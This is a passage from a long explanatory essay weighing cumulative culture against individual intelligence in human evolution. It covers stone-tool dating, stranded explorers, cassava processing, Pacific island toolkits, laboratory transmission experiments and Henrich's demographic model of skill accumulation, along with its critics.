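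*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* objects that group living and large brains both have serious drawbacks, and questions why animals would accept them just to exchange information. It cites a study of baboons in which a female's foraging skill at about one year, the age of weaning, predicted her lifetime fitness. That suggests the important skills develop before most of an animal's social life. But an unweaned baboon spends much of her time beside her mother, and van Schaik and Burkart regard mothers as important models, so the baboon study is only weak evidence against their view.

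### Three million years of tools

Comparisons of living species can't show when human abilities changed, so researchers use skulls and stone tools. Most of the table's tool dates up to 300,000 years ago come from Key (2026), *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*. Herculano-Houzel estimated the neuron numbers from skull volumes, assuming that extinct relatives of humans followed the same primate rule. The estimate for the common ancestor's brain comes from *Brain and Immune System Part II*.

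| Years ago (approximate) | Brains and bodies | Tools and ways of life |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 million | Common ancestor with chimpanzees; brain of 300–400 cubic centimetres | Probably tool use like a living chimpanzee's |
| 3.3 million | *Australopithecus* and similar species; 27–35 billion neurons | Oldest known stone tools, in Kenya |
| 1.8 million | *Homo erectus*; 62 billion neurons | Hand-axes |
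| 780,000 | | Fire in use by this date, possibly much earlier |
| 600,000 | *Homo heidelbergensis* and, later, Neanderthals; 76–90 billion neurons | Toolmaking grows rapidly more complex |
| 300,000 | Early *Homo sapiens*; brains within the modern size range | Flakes struck from carefully prepared cores |
| 12,000 | | Farming begins |
| 250 | | Industrial Revolution begins |

The first stone tools came before most of the growth in brain size. Their makers had about as many neurons as a chimpanzee or gorilla, so making a sharp flake didn't require a human-sized brain. Key's statistical estimate puts the start of deliberate flaking even earlier, about 3.9 million years ago. Brains later grew both within species and from one species to the next, at different rates. Eliezer Yudkowsky draws on this growth in his argument about AI, but skulls show a long rise rather than a single leap.

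Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to date when toolmakers came to depend on cumulative culture. They broke toolmaking into procedural units, which are distinct steps such as preparing an edge before striking a flake from it. They did this for 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology*. They also estimated a baseline for how complex tools can become without cumulative culture, using other primates' tools and stoneworking experiments, including some with inexperienced people. The baseline was one to six units.

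According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), toolmaking stayed within the baseline until about 1.8 million years ago. Between then and 600,000 years ago, it took 4 to 7 units, at most slightly above the baseline. After that, it took 5 to 18 units.

The baseline is evidence against attributing the rise to cleverer individuals, even though brains were growing in the same period. It includes people with fully modern brains who hadn't learned the craft, and they came nowhere near 18 steps. Including modern people also makes the starting date less certain, because an early toolmaker with a smaller brain may have needed help from others to manage even five or six steps. Wood, hide and plant fibre also rarely survive to be counted. Cumulative culture could therefore be older than 600,000 years, as Paige and Perreault allow when they write "at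 least".

*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the earliest cumulative culture between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. It cites late hand-axes and stone points glued to shafts, which are very hard to learn to make even by watching. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in the early African record long enough to suggest that people forgot how to make tools. That could mean each generation learned from the last, or that simple flaking is easy enough to reinvent.

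Culture may also have helped supply the energy for a larger brain. Herculano-Houzel calculates that a billion neurons use about six kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion that humans have gained over an orangutan-sized ancestor need an extra 360. An ape on raw food already spends much of the day eating and would struggle to get that much more. Cooking yields more energy in less time, and people learn it from one another. But Key regards fire use as certain only by 780,000 years ago, long after *Homo erectus* had a much larger brain than any ape, although possible traces go back as far as 1.5 million years. Slicing and pounding food with stone tools may have helped earlier. Either way, if learned practices fueled the brain's growth, as they do in Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation, that growth isn't independent evidence for raw cognition.

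### Modern brains without modern power

People had brains of modern size for nearly 290,000 years, or some ten thousand generations, before anyone farmed. This was, in a sense, a version of the experiment with infants who have nobody to learn from, although early *Homo sapiens* already had fire and stone tools. The long delay suggests that a good brain isn't enough to produce advanced technology quickly.

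Neanderthals raise the same difficulty. In Patel's interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich points out that they had larger brains than the people who replaced them. He suggests that the newcomers may even have been worse at processing information as individuals. He thinks their advantage was probably better weapons combined with institutions that kept more people in contact, but admits that nobody knows the exact combination.

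None of this excludes a cognitive threshold. Crossing a threshold might allow knowledge to start accumulating, and accumulation can be very slow at first. If a population's useful knowledge doubled every 10,000 years, it would grow about a billionfold in 300,000 years, but half of it would date from the last 10,000 years. An observer halfway through would have seen few signs of the later growth. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* cites earlier work in which cumulative culture emerged only after individuals passed certain levels of problem-solving ability. Chimpanzees had the same 300,000 years and didn't develop farming, so something about the individual must matter.

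The threshold could also have come later than brain size suggests. Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz found in *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018) that the skull reached its present rounded form only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The brain's wiring might have changed along with its shape, though no fossil could confirm it. But Henrich says the geneticist David Reich's laboratory has found no obvious large change in DNA to explain the expansion across Eurasia that began roughly 70,000 years ago.

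Climate may account for part of the delay. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argue in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001) that ice-age climates were too dry and changeable for farming. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of the ice age ending, which is hard to explain if it depended on a genetic change or a lucky inventor in each region. The further interval of roughly 11,000 years between farming and industry is better evidence for slow accumulation, because people by then had brains of modern shape and a stable climate.

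### Have human brains shrunk?

Henrich also holds that human brains have become smaller over the last 10,000 years. Patel asks whether this happened because people came to rely on a larger collective brain and so needed less of their own. If brains did shrink, they did so while human power was growing fastest, which would make it harder to attribute that growth to individual ability.

The claim rests on skull measurements. In *Decrease of Human Skull Size in the Holocene* (1988), Maciej Henneberg reported that men's skull capacity had fallen by about a tenth and women's by more. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021), Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated the fall to about 3,000 years ago. They compared human societies to ant colonies, where division of labour may let each ant manage with a smaller brain.

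Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski (2022) reanalysed DeSilva's data and found no such fall. More than half of the skulls came from the last hundred years, so there were few from which to date a change thousands of years ago. In their analysis, average brain size has stayed much the same for 300,000 years. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that brains have shrunk, but that when and why are open questions.

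Even if brains did shrink, the cause need not be genetic, and people need not have become less intelligent. Bodies also became smaller after the ice age, and early farmers were often badly nourished. Charles DeCarli and colleagues (2024), studying families in Massachusetts, found that people born in the 1970s had about 6.6 percent more space inside their skulls than people born in the 1930s. That change is too fast for evolution, so the likely causes are better health and nutrition. Worse nutrition could presumably have the opposite effect. The shrinking brain is therefore at best weak support for the cultural account.

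### Selection in the last few thousand years

Ancient DNA offers another way to investigate whether people's minds have changed since farming began. In *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation* (2024), Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues examined the DNA of more than 8,000 people who lived in western Eurasia over the last 14,000 years. They looked for gene variants that had become steadily more or less common in ways that migration and chance don't easily explain. They also calculated *polygenic scores*, which add up the small effects of many variants on a trait in people today. Scores for years of schooling, household income and intelligence-test results had all risen.

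This is evidence that selection continued well after brains reached modern size. The scores can't establish that people became cleverer, though some supporters of the raw-cognition account may read them that way. Researchers estimate the scores from people living in modern industrial societies, and Neolithic Europe had no schools. The variants might have spread because they affected health, temperament or the age at which people had children. Comparisons between siblings also show that much of the link between these variants and schooling comes from family background and differences between populations. Akbari and colleagues say it is unclear which traits were useful in the past.

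These studies also can't reveal how humans came to differ from chimpanzees because, as Key notes, there is hardly any ancient DNA from the Stone Age populations in which the brain was growing. Changes in one region also don't explain why people on other continents invented farming separately. Selection can even run the other way while a society advances. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong et al., 2017) found that variants linked to longer schooling became slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. Over the same period, Icelanders spent more and more years in school.

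## How human groups build up knowledge

Humans differ from apes and from extinct relatives in both brains and culture, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Comparisons between groups of modern people largely avoid this problem, because their brains are much alike and they differ mainly in what they have learned. If good reasoning is enough for people to adapt to a new environment, intelligent newcomers with a strong motive should be able to work out how to live there.

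### Stranded explorers

In 1845 Sir John Franklin left Britain with two ships and about 130 men to find the Northwest Passage, the sea route through Arctic Canada. Boyd and colleagues call it the best-equipped expedition in British polar exploration, with an extensive library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island. When food ran short, the men set off on foot, and all died of starvation and scurvy. Lead from their tinned food may have made things worse.

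The Netsilik, a Central Inuit people, had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived in 1903 and stayed for two winters. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and drive dog teams. His expedition survived and became the first to sail the whole passage. Boyd and colleagues argue that Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Inuit and had two years to use that intelligence, but lacked the local knowledge.

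In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in Australia and lived largely on nardoo, a fern whose spore cases the local Yandruwandha people ground into flour. Burke and Wills ate a good deal of it but grew weaker and died. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and one explanation for their deaths is that the explorers copied the grinding but missed other steps that make the flour safe. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

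These are selected anecdotes. People remember such expeditions because they ended badly, and nobody has counted how many stranded parties managed well on their own. The comparison with Amundsen is also uneven, because he had only six companions. An island that feeds scattered families of hunters might not feed more than a hundred sailors in one place, whatever they know. Sick men also reason and hunt badly. The cases are still good evidence that intelligence and a year or two of effort can't be relied on to replace local knowledge. They are much weaker evidence about how people created that knowledge, since the Inuit's ancestors may have worked out much of it by reasoning over many generations.

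### Useful practices that nobody can explain

We can test whether reasoning created a practice by asking whether its users know why it works. Bitter varieties of cassava, a root crop also called manioc, contain cyanide. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, thorough leaching and toasting make them edible, but even amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the long term.

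In his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash cassava roots, then leave part of the pulp for two days before baking it. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but not chronic cyanide poisoning. A sensible woman who tested each step would probably conclude that most of them were a waste of time, and her family might not fall ill for years. She would do worse than a woman who copied her mother. The Portuguese took cassava to Africa in the seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods of preparing it, and chronic cyanide poisoning still occurs there.

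Boyd and colleagues describe something similar in Fiji, where taboos stop pregnant and breastfeeding women from eating fish species that often carry toxins. The women agree about which species to avoid but give quite different reasons. They seem to pass on the taboos without much explanation, and to learn them especially from prestigious women.

Some traditional technologies are easier for their users to understand. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood (2021) questioned Hadza hunters in Tanzania about the bows they make, and found that the men understood some, but not all, of what makes a bow powerful. This partial understanding is probably more typical than the cassava case, since an archer can see within seconds how far an arrow flies, while a cook can't see the effects of cyanide.

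Children imitate in a way that suits practices like cassava processing. When an adult opens a puzzle box using both necessary and pointless actions, children copy all of them, even those they could see are unnecessary. Chimpanzees mostly skip the pointless actions and get the reward more efficiently, but the children's approach gives higher *copying fidelity*, the accuracy with which a skill passes from one learner to the next. A learner who drops every step that seems useless will also drop the steps whose purpose is hidden. However, faithful copiers also preserve useless and harmful customs.

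### Toolkits on Pacific islands

If knowledge depends on a population and not just on the individuals in it, larger and better-connected populations should have more of it. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, tested this with the fishing tools of ten island groups around the time of early European contact. They counted the types of tool and measured complexity by the number of working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has 16.

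Islands with more people had more tools and more complicated ones. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 types, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Hawaii thus had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five times as many types of tool. Contact with other islands also seemed to matter. Ridley's *Pacific fishing technology and the catallaxy* compares Yap, which traded widely and had 43 tools, with the remote Santa Cruz group, which had nearly as many people but only 24 tools.

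Two earlier studies had found no effect of population, but both used peoples living on continents. Kline and Boyd argue that those studies weren't a proper test because they had no data on contact between neighbours. Islands are easier to treat as separate populations, but the sample has only ten, and some don't fit the pattern. The Trobriand Islands had about 8,000 people and 19 tools, while Tikopia, with about 1,500 people, had 22. Read (*Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, 2012) reexamined the Oceanian data, along with data from Tasmania and the Arctic, and rejected Kline and Boyd's conclusion.

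### Lost tools

A population that shrinks or becomes isolated should lose knowledge, and the best-documented example is the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic seems to have killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so the group lost the tools as well as the people who knew how to make them. Explorers who spent winters there in 1853 and 1861 reported that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, no bows and arrows, and no leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. They couldn't hunt caribou, and they caught few of the char that filled the local streams.

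The Polar Inuit remembered that these tools had existed but couldn't recreate them. In about 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. Around 1900, their kayaks still resembled the broad Baffin Island type rather than the slim ones of West Greenland.

This case is harder to dismiss than Franklin's. The Polar Inuit were at home, had about 40 years, and knew what they were trying to make. Hardship after the epidemic may have left them little time or material for experiments, but their quick adoption of the tools suggests that they mostly lacked knowledge.

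Tasmania is a more famous but weaker example. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and the archaeologist Rhys Jones argued that its people's technology then slowly became simpler. Henrich offered an explanation in 2004, using a mathematical model in which learners try to copy the best expert of the previous generation and mostly fall short. A large population will usually produce someone who equals or surpasses that expert, but a small one often won't, so its skills decline.

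Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) object in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* that bone points are the only type of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, probably about 4,000 years ago. Bone points are also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians still made woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. If the population had been losing its hardest skills for lack of experts, it should have lost these before it lost bone points.

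Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to most of this critique in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* but left Tasmania for a separate paper, saying only that bone tools must be considered together with the whole set of skills they belonged to. That is reasonable if the bone points were, say, part of a method for making fitted clothes. But it doesn't explain why the canoes and baskets survived, and as things stand Tasmania adds little to the case.

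### Does population size matter?

Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the wider claim. They found eight studies testing population size against at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Only two supported population size, the Oceanian study and one of small-scale farmers and herders. In four others, only environmental risk predicted complexity. Risk is thought to matter because a failed hunt does more harm where food is unreliable, so people there make more elaborate tools that fail less often. Dwight Read and Claes Andersson go further in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020), claiming that all the data on hunter-gatherers' tools support the risk explanation and contradict Henrich's model.

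Henrich and colleagues reply that most of the negative studies measured the size of local groups, whereas their theory concerns the number of people who share information, which can be much larger. One data set counted nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, although the Shoshone intermarried, formed alliances and held annual communal rituals. Many of their neighbours traded over long distances and used common shell currencies. Testing the theory on such groups is a bit like counting the kinds of tools in different American cities and expecting the small cities to have fewer.

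The head counts were also poor. For 15 native peoples of California and nearby areas, Henrich and colleagues compared the figures in the main source for the negative studies with an older survey that included only well-founded estimates. The two sources agreed on only one of the 15. For the North Foothills Yokuts, the main source gave 360 people and the survey gave 3,900. Several of the negative studies also reused much of the same data, so they don't amount to six independent failures.

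Bad population figures would hide a real effect, so the negative results are weaker evidence than Vaesen and colleagues suggest. However, bad figures don't explain why risk did predict toolkits in several of the same samples. Henrich and colleagues accept that risk and climate can matter alongside population. But until someone directly measures contact between hunter-gatherer groups, supporters of the population explanation can dismiss any negative result by saying that the groups were connected.

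The evidence is better for people who farm or herd. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits across 40 such groups. Mark Collard is one of Henrich's critics, so the result is unlikely to reflect a bias in Henrich's favor.

Vaesen and colleagues suggest that specialisation could produce such results. Hawaii could support people who spent their lives building canoes, while everyone on a tiny island has to do every kind of work. Henrich and colleagues answer that specialisation is itself partly a result of accumulating more knowledge than one person can learn. Which side is right on this point matters little for the comparison with the raw-cognition account, because either way the larger society can do more by dividing knowledge among more people,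 without any of them being cleverer.

The two sides also disagree about whom people learn from. If children learned only from their parents, a skilled stranger would make no difference, and Henrich's model wouldn't work. Vaesen and colleagues cite several studies in which members of small-scale societies said they had learned mostly from a parent. Henrich and colleagues think such answers describe only the first stage of learning, and that people later update what they know if they meet someone more skilled. Among the Aka of central Africa, most people name a parent as their teacher, but boys learn elephant hunting from great hunters. In another study in the Congo Basin, adults' food taboos no longer matched those of their parents. This two-stage pattern seems plausible, since people would probably notice if a neighbour brought home more meat.

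### Groups in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can fix the size of a group and record everything its members see. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had players in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen make tools in a computer game. They showed every group how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. The net earned more but was easy to get wrong. Players could see how well others in their group had done and choose whom to copy.

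Larger groups improved their tools more often and were much less likely to lose the difficult skill of making nets. By the end of the game, nobody was still making nets in 8 of the 15 pairs, 5 of the 12 groups of four, 2 of the 12 groups of eight and 1 of the 12 groups of sixteen.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. They calculated how many groups should have dropped the net if people in large groups behaved like people in small ones, and found that more had dropped it. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, objected that this calculation treats group members as independent. He estimated that a player alone would have an 80 percent chance of ending up with only the simple tool. That would give a 36 percent chance that at least one member of a pair still makes nets, and a 97 percent chance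 for a group of sixteen. These figures fit the results well.

The larger groups may therefore have kept the net mainly because they had more people who might manage to make it. The share of individuals making nets rose somewhat with group size, but the rise could have been due to chance. The result supports Henrich's argument, which needs only that a skill survives somewhere in the group, where others can copy it later. The result is not good evidence that people in larger groups learn better.

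In *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) instead varied the number of teachers. In one experiment, participants used image-editing software to recreate a picture, and each could learn from either one or five members of the previous "generation". Over ten generations, performance improved steadily with five teachers and didn't improve with one. A second experiment began with people trained to tie a set of difficult knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster with one teacher. In the last generation of both experiments, every participant with five teachers did better than every participant with one.

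A learner with five teachers can copy the best one, and can also combine tricks from several of them. Kempe and Mesoudi's *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* had 80 participants solve jigsaw puzzles, and found that people who saw the work of three predecessors did better than people who saw the work of one. Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen (2010) found no such advantage when people made paper aeroplanes. Henrich and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy for extra teachers to help.

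Henrich and colleagues ask why the effect should be so strong in the laboratory if it is unimportant elsewhere. One possible answer is that the experiments make it easy to tell who is worth copying. In the net game, players could see each other's success. Outside the laboratory, a hunter may have a good month by luck, and a cook has no score showing which of her neighbours is slowly being poisoned. The experiments show convincingly that more teachers help when learners can recognise good work, but not how often learners can do so.

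### A wheel that improved without better understanding

The main rival to the cultural account of accumulation is the *cognitive niche*, an idea that John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed in 1987 and Steven Pinker later developed. On this view, humans succeed mainly by reasoning about cause and effect. Knowledge can still build up, but people mostly pass on an understanding of why something works, which somebody first had to reason out. Boyd and colleagues instead expect useful designs to accumulate even when nobody understands them.

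An experiment with students in Lille tested this difference directly. Each participant had five attempts to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a sliding weight. Only two things affect its speed. It spins up more easily if the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start if its centre of mass is off to one side in the right position. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and everyone after the first person in a chain saw the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. Afterwards everyone took a ten-question test, predicting which of two wheels would be faster.

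The wheels' average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour in the first generation to 146 in the fifth, close to the highest possible speed of about 154. The fifth generation scored 4.5 out of 10 on the test, about the same as the first generation's 4.6, so they understood the wheels no better than the people who had started from nothing.

In another 14 chains, participants could also write a theory for the next person. This made no clear difference to the speed of the wheels. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and only six of the 56 people who inherited one got a theory that covered both factors that matter. People who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse. They also tried a narrower range of wheels, so they had fewer chances to notice what their theory left out.

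The experiment is good evidence that a design can improve faster than its makers' understanding, but it has several limits. The students scored better than chance, and they mostly tried wheels from the more promising part of the range, which must have sped up the improvement. The measurements also allow for a rise in understanding of up to about one point in ten over the five generations. More fundamentally, the experimenters had already designed the wheel, the track and the sliding weights, and they told each student exactly how fast every wheel had gone, so the students only had to adjust the positions of the four weights.

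### The case for technical reasoning

François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud argue in *The elephant in the room* (2020) that researchers have focused too much on social skills and too little on *technical reasoning*, the ability to work out how objects will act on one another. Someone who sees a finished tool can often infer how it works and how to make it without watching anyone do so. Damage to part of the left parietal lobe can leave people unable to use familiar or new tools sensibly, which suggests that technical reasoning is separate from social understanding. On this view, people copy tools well because they partly understand them, and improving them depends on the same ability.

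Osiurak and colleagues later repeated part of the wheel experiment in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021). The wheels improved again, but this time so did people's understanding. Together, the two results suggest that whether understanding grows along with a technology depends on the details of the task and how researchers test understanding.

The later result also leaves the direction of cause uncertain, and it could run both ways. Better understanding may have led people to build better wheels. People who inherited a fast wheel may also have come to understand it because earlier improvements gave them a good example to learn from. If so, part of what looks like individual reasoning is a product of accumulation.

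How much people need to reason to build up knowledge seems to depend on the kind of improvement they are making. Boyd and colleagues point out that any small change to a reasonably good bow has about an even chance of improving it, whereas a large change will usually spoil it. A bowmaker can also copy the general shape from the best bowmaker in his village and the sinew lashing from the best hunter in the next one, and end up with a better bow than either of theirs. He needs to recognise a good bow, but he doesn't need to know why it is good. Inventing the bow probably took more understanding. In *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (2022), Derex similarly distinguishes making an existing technology more efficient from finding a new physical effect to exploit.

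Real inventions often mix the two. Greenland hunters in the early nineteenth century found that a kayak veered off course when they put down the paddle to aim a gun. In 1824 a respected hunter called Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which didn't help, and then attached a wooden plate imitating the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and tended to break. Younger hunters copied him, made their plates badly, and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden plates kept the kayak steady, and over the next 50 years others refined them into the modern kayak keel. Reimer used reasoning to identify the problem and borrow a promising idea, but the design that worked came from an accident that other people noticed and kept.

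For a group to accumulate knowledge, each person therefore seems to need a fair amount of intelligence, though much less than it would take to invent the results alone. Most animals may fall below this minimum, if they resemble the weaker agents in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, which gave one another nothing reliable to copy. Franklin's sailors, the Netsilik and the students in Lille were all well above it. Comparing them can show how much difference accumulated knowledge makes between people with similar brains, but not how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees arose when human ancestors first became clever enough to accumulate it.

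## Mathematical models of when knowledge accumulates

Human ancestors may have needed to become only slightly better at learning before their knowledge began to build up. Mathematical models can test this idea. In most of them, a population gains knowledge through invention and lucky mistakes, and loses some through bad copying. The *accumulation threshold* is the point beyond which it gains knowledge faster than it loses it. A population just above the threshold and one just below it have almost the same abilities, but after enough generations they know very different amounts.

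### How long a skill survives

Suppose a skill passes down a single line of people, and each learner acquires it from the person before with probability *p*. The line lasts 1/(1 − *p*) people on average, counting the inventor. That is 10 people if copying works 90 percent of the time, 20 at 95 percent, and 100 at 99 percent. Improvements matter much less when copying is poor. Going from 50 to 55 percent lengthens the average line only from 2 people to 2.2.

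A longer line of learners gives people more chances to improve the skill before it disappears. Suppose each person who learns it has a 1 in 15 chance of making it better. The chance that someone improves it before the line breaks is about 38 percent if copying works 90 percent of the time, and 56 percent if it works 95 percent of the time. The gap widens over repeated improvements. The chance that the line lasts long enough for ten is about 1 in 18,000 in the first case and 1 in 340 in the second. A small rise in copying fidelity therefore matters most for skills that take many steps to develop.

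A skill passed along a single line of learners is always lost eventually. Suppose instead that everyone with the skill tries to teach it to two new people, and that there are always more people to teach. If each attempt works half the time or less, each person leaves no more than one successor on average, and the skill is certain to die out. If attempts work 55 percent of the time, the skill has about a one in three chance of lasting indefinitely. At 70 percent, the chance is about four in five. In this model, a gradual improvement in copying does cross a threshold, at a success rate of 50 percent.

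### Gains against losses

In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated a group's whole stock of skills. Each group began with two simple skills out of a possible ten. At each of 5,000 steps, it invented another of the ten from scratch, combined two skills, modified one, or lost one. Less useful skills were more likely to disappear. Lewis and Laland varied how often each event happened and treated the rate of loss as a stand-in for copying fidelity, since badly copied skills don't last as long.

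When losses made up more than half of all events, groups had few skills and sometimes none. At half, some culture accumulated. At 40 percent, the number, complexity and usefulness of skills rose sharply. The loss rate explained 75 percent of the variation in an overall measure of cumulative culture. The rate of combination explained 30 percent, and the rate of invention from scratch had no clear effect.

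Much of this follows from simple arithmetic. If a group loses a skill on 60 percent of steps and gains one on the other 40 percent, it soon has none left. If the percentages are reversed, it gains a net one skill every five steps, or about 1,000 over the whole simulation. The threshold falls near one half because of the way the model counts events, so that figure can't be applied to real groups. The more general and useful result is that a small change in the loss rate can decide whether a group ends up with hundreds of skills or hardly any, because the same small surplus or deficit is repeated thousands of times.

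The small role of invention is also partly a result of the model's design. Groups could invent only the ten simple skills, so this source of novelty soon ran out. With losses at 40 percent, growth levelled off if most of the gains came from invention, but could become exponential if most came from combining and modifying skills. Lewis and Laland acknowledge that nobody in the model could invent a complex skill from scratch, but they think real inventors rarely do so either. A proponent of the raw-cognition account could still object that the model leaves out the ability that matters most.

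Losing few skills can also be a disadvantage, because groups that often modified skills but rarely lost them accumulated many poor versions alongside the good ones. Some knowledge can improve through very simple copying. In *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, simulated travellers found better routes over successive generations without sophisticated communication or thought, as pigeons seem to. This kind of improvement soon reaches its limit, though, because a route can't be shorter than a straight line.

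### How many learners a skill needs

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, added the number of learners to the calculation in a model meant to explain why Tasmania lost tools. Each of a population's *N* learners has a score for how well they perform a skill. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the best performer, and the most common result is a score *a* points below that expert's. But attempts vary by an amount that depends on *b*, and occasionally a learner does better than the expert through luck or a useful mistake.

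Henrich assumes that scores follow a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of very good performers. On this curve the average is 0.577*b* above the most common score, and the best of *N* people is, on average, *b* ln *N* above the average person, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each generation therefore gains *b* ln *N* by copying the best performer instead of an average one. It loses *a* − 0.577*b* through imperfect copying. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives

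change in average skill = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

The skill improves if this is positive and declines if it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the accumulation threshold, the number of learners at which the skill holds steady:

N* = exp(*a*/*b* − 0.577)

The ratio *a*/*b* measures how hard the skill is to copy compared with how much people's attempts vary. The table shows the threshold for several values of this ratio and the proportion of learners who do at least as well as the expert.

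| *a*/*b* | Learners who match or beat the expert | Learners needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 55 | 31 |
| 5 | 1 in 149 | 83 |
| 6 | 1 in 404 | 227 |
| 7 | 1 in 1,097 | 616 |
| 8 | 1 in 2,981 | 1,674 |

Lowering the ratio from 6 to 5 reduces the threshold from about 227 people to about 83. If *b* is one point and *a* is 6, a group of 150 loses about 0.4 points of skill per generation. If the group's learning improves by a sixth, so that *a* falls to 5, it gains about 0.6 points per generation instead.

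More variation among attempts helps, because the population advances through its exceptional successes. Copying fidelity therefore has a less simple effect than it did in the single line of learners. If people become more careful, so that they fall only half as far short (*a*) but also vary only half as much (*b*), the ratio of *a* to *b* stays the same and so does the threshold. If everyone copied perfectly, skill would never decline, but it would never improve either. Copies of a single AI model might have a similar problem if they all tended to make the same mistakes.

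Henrich's equation also gives each skill its own population threshold. A hundred learners can sustain skills with a ratio of up to about 5.2, a thousand up to 7.5 and ten thousand up to 9.8. A growing population would cross a long series of these thresholds, so its technology as a whole might improve quite smoothly. The gains shrink as the population grows, because raising the limit by another 2.3 takes ten times as many people. This roughly matches the pattern in the Pacific islands, where the number of fishing tools increased much more slowly than population.

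### Objections to Henrich's model

Critics object most to the assumption that everyone copies the single best performer. Henrich made this assumption partly to simplify the mathematics, but it is also cautious when the aim is to explain the loss of a skill. If a skill declines even when everyone copies the best performer, it will presumably decline faster when they choose badly. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, accepts this but points out that when the aim is to explain a gain, the assumption exaggerates how much a larger population will improve. Vaesen tested a related model, which Powell and colleagues had used to explain the spread of more complex technology late in the Stone Age. The benefit of a larger population disappeared when learners copied people at random or copied whatever was most common.

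Henrich and colleagues reply that hardly anyone learns in only one of these ways. A young hunter might pick the three best hunters he knows and do whatever most of them do. Henrich's original paper also covers the case in which some learners copy the expert and the rest copy their parents. If only a tenth copy the expert, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the threshold stays the same. That second result depends on the convenient assumption that copying a parent loses no skill on average. If children fall as far short of their parents as other learners do of the expert, the population needs to be larger. Still, Henrich and colleagues seem right that a minority of selective learners can be enough for skill to accumulate.

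The choice of the Gumbel distribution also affects the results. Vaesen replaced it with a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. The model still produced Henrich's threshold, but skills became less sensitive to population size because a normal distribution produces fewer extraordinary performers. Going from 100 people to 1,000 raises the expected score of the best one by about 1.8 standard deviations on a Gumbel curve, but by only about 0.7 on a normal curve. Nobody knows which curve describes the skill of adult arrow-makers, for example.

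Vaesen and colleagues add that people can respond to a loss of skill in ways the model leaves out. For example, a population that catches 100 fish a day with nets might lose some members to disease and then catch only 90. On Henrich's account, it should eventually switch to something easier, such as fishing with a line, but with fewer people to feed, it might keep using nets. People could also practise more, store more food or trade with their neighbours. More practice would lower *a*, which the model treats as fixed for a given skill.

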